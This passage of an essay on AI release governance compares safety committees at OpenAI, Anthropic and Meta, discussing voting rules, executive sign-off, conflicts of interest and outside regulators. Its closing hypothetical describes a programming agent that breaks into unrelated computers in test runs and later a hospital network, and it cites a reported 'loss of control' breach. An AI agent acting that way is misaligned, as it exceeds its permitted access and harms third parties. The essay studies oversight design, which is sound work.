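| All five vote, either rule | 68% | 6% |
| One absent, three votes needed to object | 48% | 3% |
| One absent, three votes needed to approve | 82% | 18% |

If a committee must approve each release, rather than only being able to object, an empty seat makes a launch harder instead of easier. Executives then have a reason to fill vacancies and brief the members properly. Required approval also leaves a record of every release. However, a committee that must approve releases holds up three times as many safe models as one that can only object.

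Either power is useful only if the committee can enforce it. Schuett and his co-authors warn that a company that breaks a contract with its ethics board would typically have to pay compensation and could not be forced to comply. Rights attached to a special class of shares, like the LTBT's, are more secure. Courts sometimes order a party to perform a contract when money would be an inadequate remedy, and a committee trying to stop a dangerous release could argue this well, but it would have to do so quickly.

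The main objection to requiring the committee's approval is that it gives management an excuse, much as delegating to a deputy with a real choice did in the Zurich experiment. It seems better to keep the veto and address the objection by making the committee's approval necessary but not sufficient. The executive would still have to decide that the model was safe and sign the decision.

### A named executive

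OpenAI's framework already specifies who decides on a release. A stricter rule would require that person to sign a short statement before each major release, explaining why they believe the model is safe enough and confirming that the committee has received the results of every required test. The signer could not delegate this confirmation to the committee, because it concerns what the signer told the committee. If a result was later found to be missing, the signer would clearly be responsible for the omission.

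Company law offers a precedent with a mixed record. Since 2002, chief executives of listed US companies have had to personally certify their companies' accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied the first round of certifications, which regulators required from several hundred large companies that summer, and found that investors hardly reacted, whether or not an executive signed. Investors may already have known which companies' accounts to trust, or may have thought signing made no difference.

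A signature matters more when a regulator will act on it. British banks have had to assign responsibilities to named senior managers since 2016. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He was fined personally but kept his job.

Requiring an executive's signature has drawbacks too. A nervous executive may demand so many written reassurances that staff have too little time for testing, or he may have a junior colleague sign instead and take the risk. Companies can limit the paperwork by requiring a signature only for major releases, and can prevent scapegoating by allowing nobody below the chief executive to sign for those. No experiment has tested whether people still blame a principal as much when he and a committee both approve a decision, so it is plausible but unproven that signing stops an executive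 from shifting blame to the committee.

### Advice that the company has to answer

An executive can ignore private advice without explaining why. If the committee puts its advice in writing and the company has to publish a response, the executive has to give a reason that other people can judge. Meta can refuse the Oversight Board's policy recommendations, as it largely did over its 2025 rule changes, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

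Anthropic has shown that an AI company can tolerate published disagreement. It lets METR review parts of its risk reports and publish the results. Of the section on automated AI research in the February 2026 report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and question framing. The review does not seem to have revealed anything dangerous or deterred Anthropic from allowing more, since METR published two reviews of the August report that autumn.

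METR's researchers, however, write for publication from the start. Committee members who have to question executives face to face might become guarded, as some Federal Reserve officials did. Publishing only the conclusion and a vote count without names would reduce that problem, though members would probably still be somewhat less frank.

The timing of publication also causes friction. OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay is sensible when a criminal could use the weakness, but it needs a deadline, because a company that controls the schedule can hold up publication by working on a fix until nobody cares about the problem.

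### Conflicts and recusal

The Cain experiment suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse, so the safer rule is to avoid the conflict or keep the conflicted person out of the decision. Anthropic avoided financial conflicts among its trustees but has been less strict with evaluators. Its first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. In an open letter mentioned in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a company with which they have other significant business.

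OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal might show Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might one day buy it. OpenAI's rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods could help if they cover acquisitions as well as jobs.

Few people understand the newest models, and strict conflict-of-interest rules leave fewer of them eligible to serve. A committee could instead require members to sell their shares in the company and recuse themselves from decisions about projects they once led. But if the committee needs three votes to object to a release, each recusal removes a possible objection and makes a dangerous release more likely.

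### Someone outside who can act

All of these features can fail at once if the company controls everyone who might complain. Caputo, who wants much stronger internal protections, still thinks some outside regulation is necessary. An outside forum can also question the committee's members as well as the executives, which addresses the worry that an independent committee is accountable to nobody.

OpenAI has faced the hardest questions from such a forum. In November 2026 California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The case may reveal more about what the SSC knew than the committee has published. It also shows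 that relying on courts is slow, since California sued four months after the breach and a judgment could take years.

A regulator with its own engineers could act faster. Earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he included embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law. An agency could block safe models or approve dangerous ones, and companies could capture it or politicians weaken it. But OpenAI and Anthropic would at least no longer choose who examines them.

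### How four bodies compare

In the table below, "not public" means the company or committee has withheld the information, and "not reported" means only that public accounts of the committee do not mention it.

| Feature | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal outside the principals' control | No: the Foundation's directors choose and can replace members | Partly: trustees elect successors after consulting the company | Partly: the board picks members, but founders cannot vote out the trust's directors | Partly: recruits its own members; trustees cannot remove them for their decisions |
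| Direct access to staff and tests | Partly: mostly briefings, with some contact with safety teams | Partly: may request information, with exceptions | Partly: receives staff reports required by SB 53; otherwise not reported | Partly: depends on Meta's answers |
| Own budget and experts | Not public | Partly: may ask Anthropic for resources | Not reported | Yes: a trust that Meta funds in advance |
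| Required approval | Partly: can halt a release; terms of its approval right not public | No | Not reported | Only for individual posts, where its rulings bind Meta |
| Named executive signs | Partly: the chief executive or a delegate decides; any signed statement is not public | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| Written advice and published response | No: proceedings are confidential | No published advice | Not reported | Yes |
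| Conflict rules | Partly: policies required, but no ban on owning stock | Yes: trustees have no financial stake | Partly: no executives; rules on stock not reported | Partly: Meta is the trust's only funder |
| Outside forum with power to act | Yes: two attorneys general and the courts | Partly: only Anthropic and large stockholders can sue | Partly: stockholders can sue directors | No: nobody outside enforces its policy advice |

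The SSC has the strongest powers over a release and the strongest outside forum, but the public sees almost nothing of its work. Meta's Oversight Board is far more open and has its own funding, but has no say over which products Meta launches.

### One disputed release, twice

Imagine that a company plans to launch a programming agent on 1 June. On 10 May, a tester finds that the agent broke into a computer unrelated to its task in 4 of 500 trial runs. Her manager suspects a fault in the test, and the head of product wants to keep the launch date. The table shows how the decision would be handled by an advisory board appointed by the chief executive, and by a committee with the features described above.

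| Step | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May: the result | The tester emails her manager. Nobody signs anything, and only he can ask about it | The result enters a log that the committee's staff read. The tester signs it, and her manager adds his doubts in writing |
| 15 May: the briefing | The head of product shows a slide reporting "no significant issues". Members could ask questions but have no reason to | The chief executive signs a list of every required test. Members question the tester and an embedded evaluator |
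| 18 May: the advice | The minutes record that the board "received an update" | The committee votes 3–2 to withhold approval and writes two pages of reasons |
| 25 May: the decision | The chief executive's delegate approves the launch in a meeting and gives no reasons | The chief executive replies in writing, accepts a delay and orders a repair and 2,000 new runs |
| Launch | On 1 June the company announces that its independent safety board reviewed the model | On 29 June, after no break-ins in the new runs, the committee approves 4–1. The chief executive signs his own statement, and the company publishes both votes |

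The new runs are reassuring, but they do not prove the agent is safe. After 2,000 runs without a break-in, the true break-in rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If customers ran the agent a million times a day, that would allow up to 1,500 break-ins daily. A good committee would ask about this before voting, and might approve only a limited launch. The lone dissenter may have thought even a limited launch was too risky.

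Suppose the agent breaks into a hospital's network in August. Under the weak design, the company says its safety board reviewed the model, and the board members say they saw one slide. The delegate says he relied on the board. Only the tester and her manager know about the 10 May email, and it may take a lawsuit and a year or more for anyone else to read it.

Under the strong design, the attorney general can ask for the file the same week. She can ask the chief executive why he thought 2,000 runs were enough, the four members why they agreed, and the fifth member what worried her. If they do not have good answers, she knows which of them to take to court.

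The strong design would have looked worse if the manager had been right and the test had been faulty. The company would have lost four weeks and perhaps some customers to a competitor, and its executives would have had to explain to investors why a committee had delayed a safe product. Critics could at least have seen from the written reasons what the committee knew on 18 May, and the test's designers would have had to fix the test before the next model arrived.
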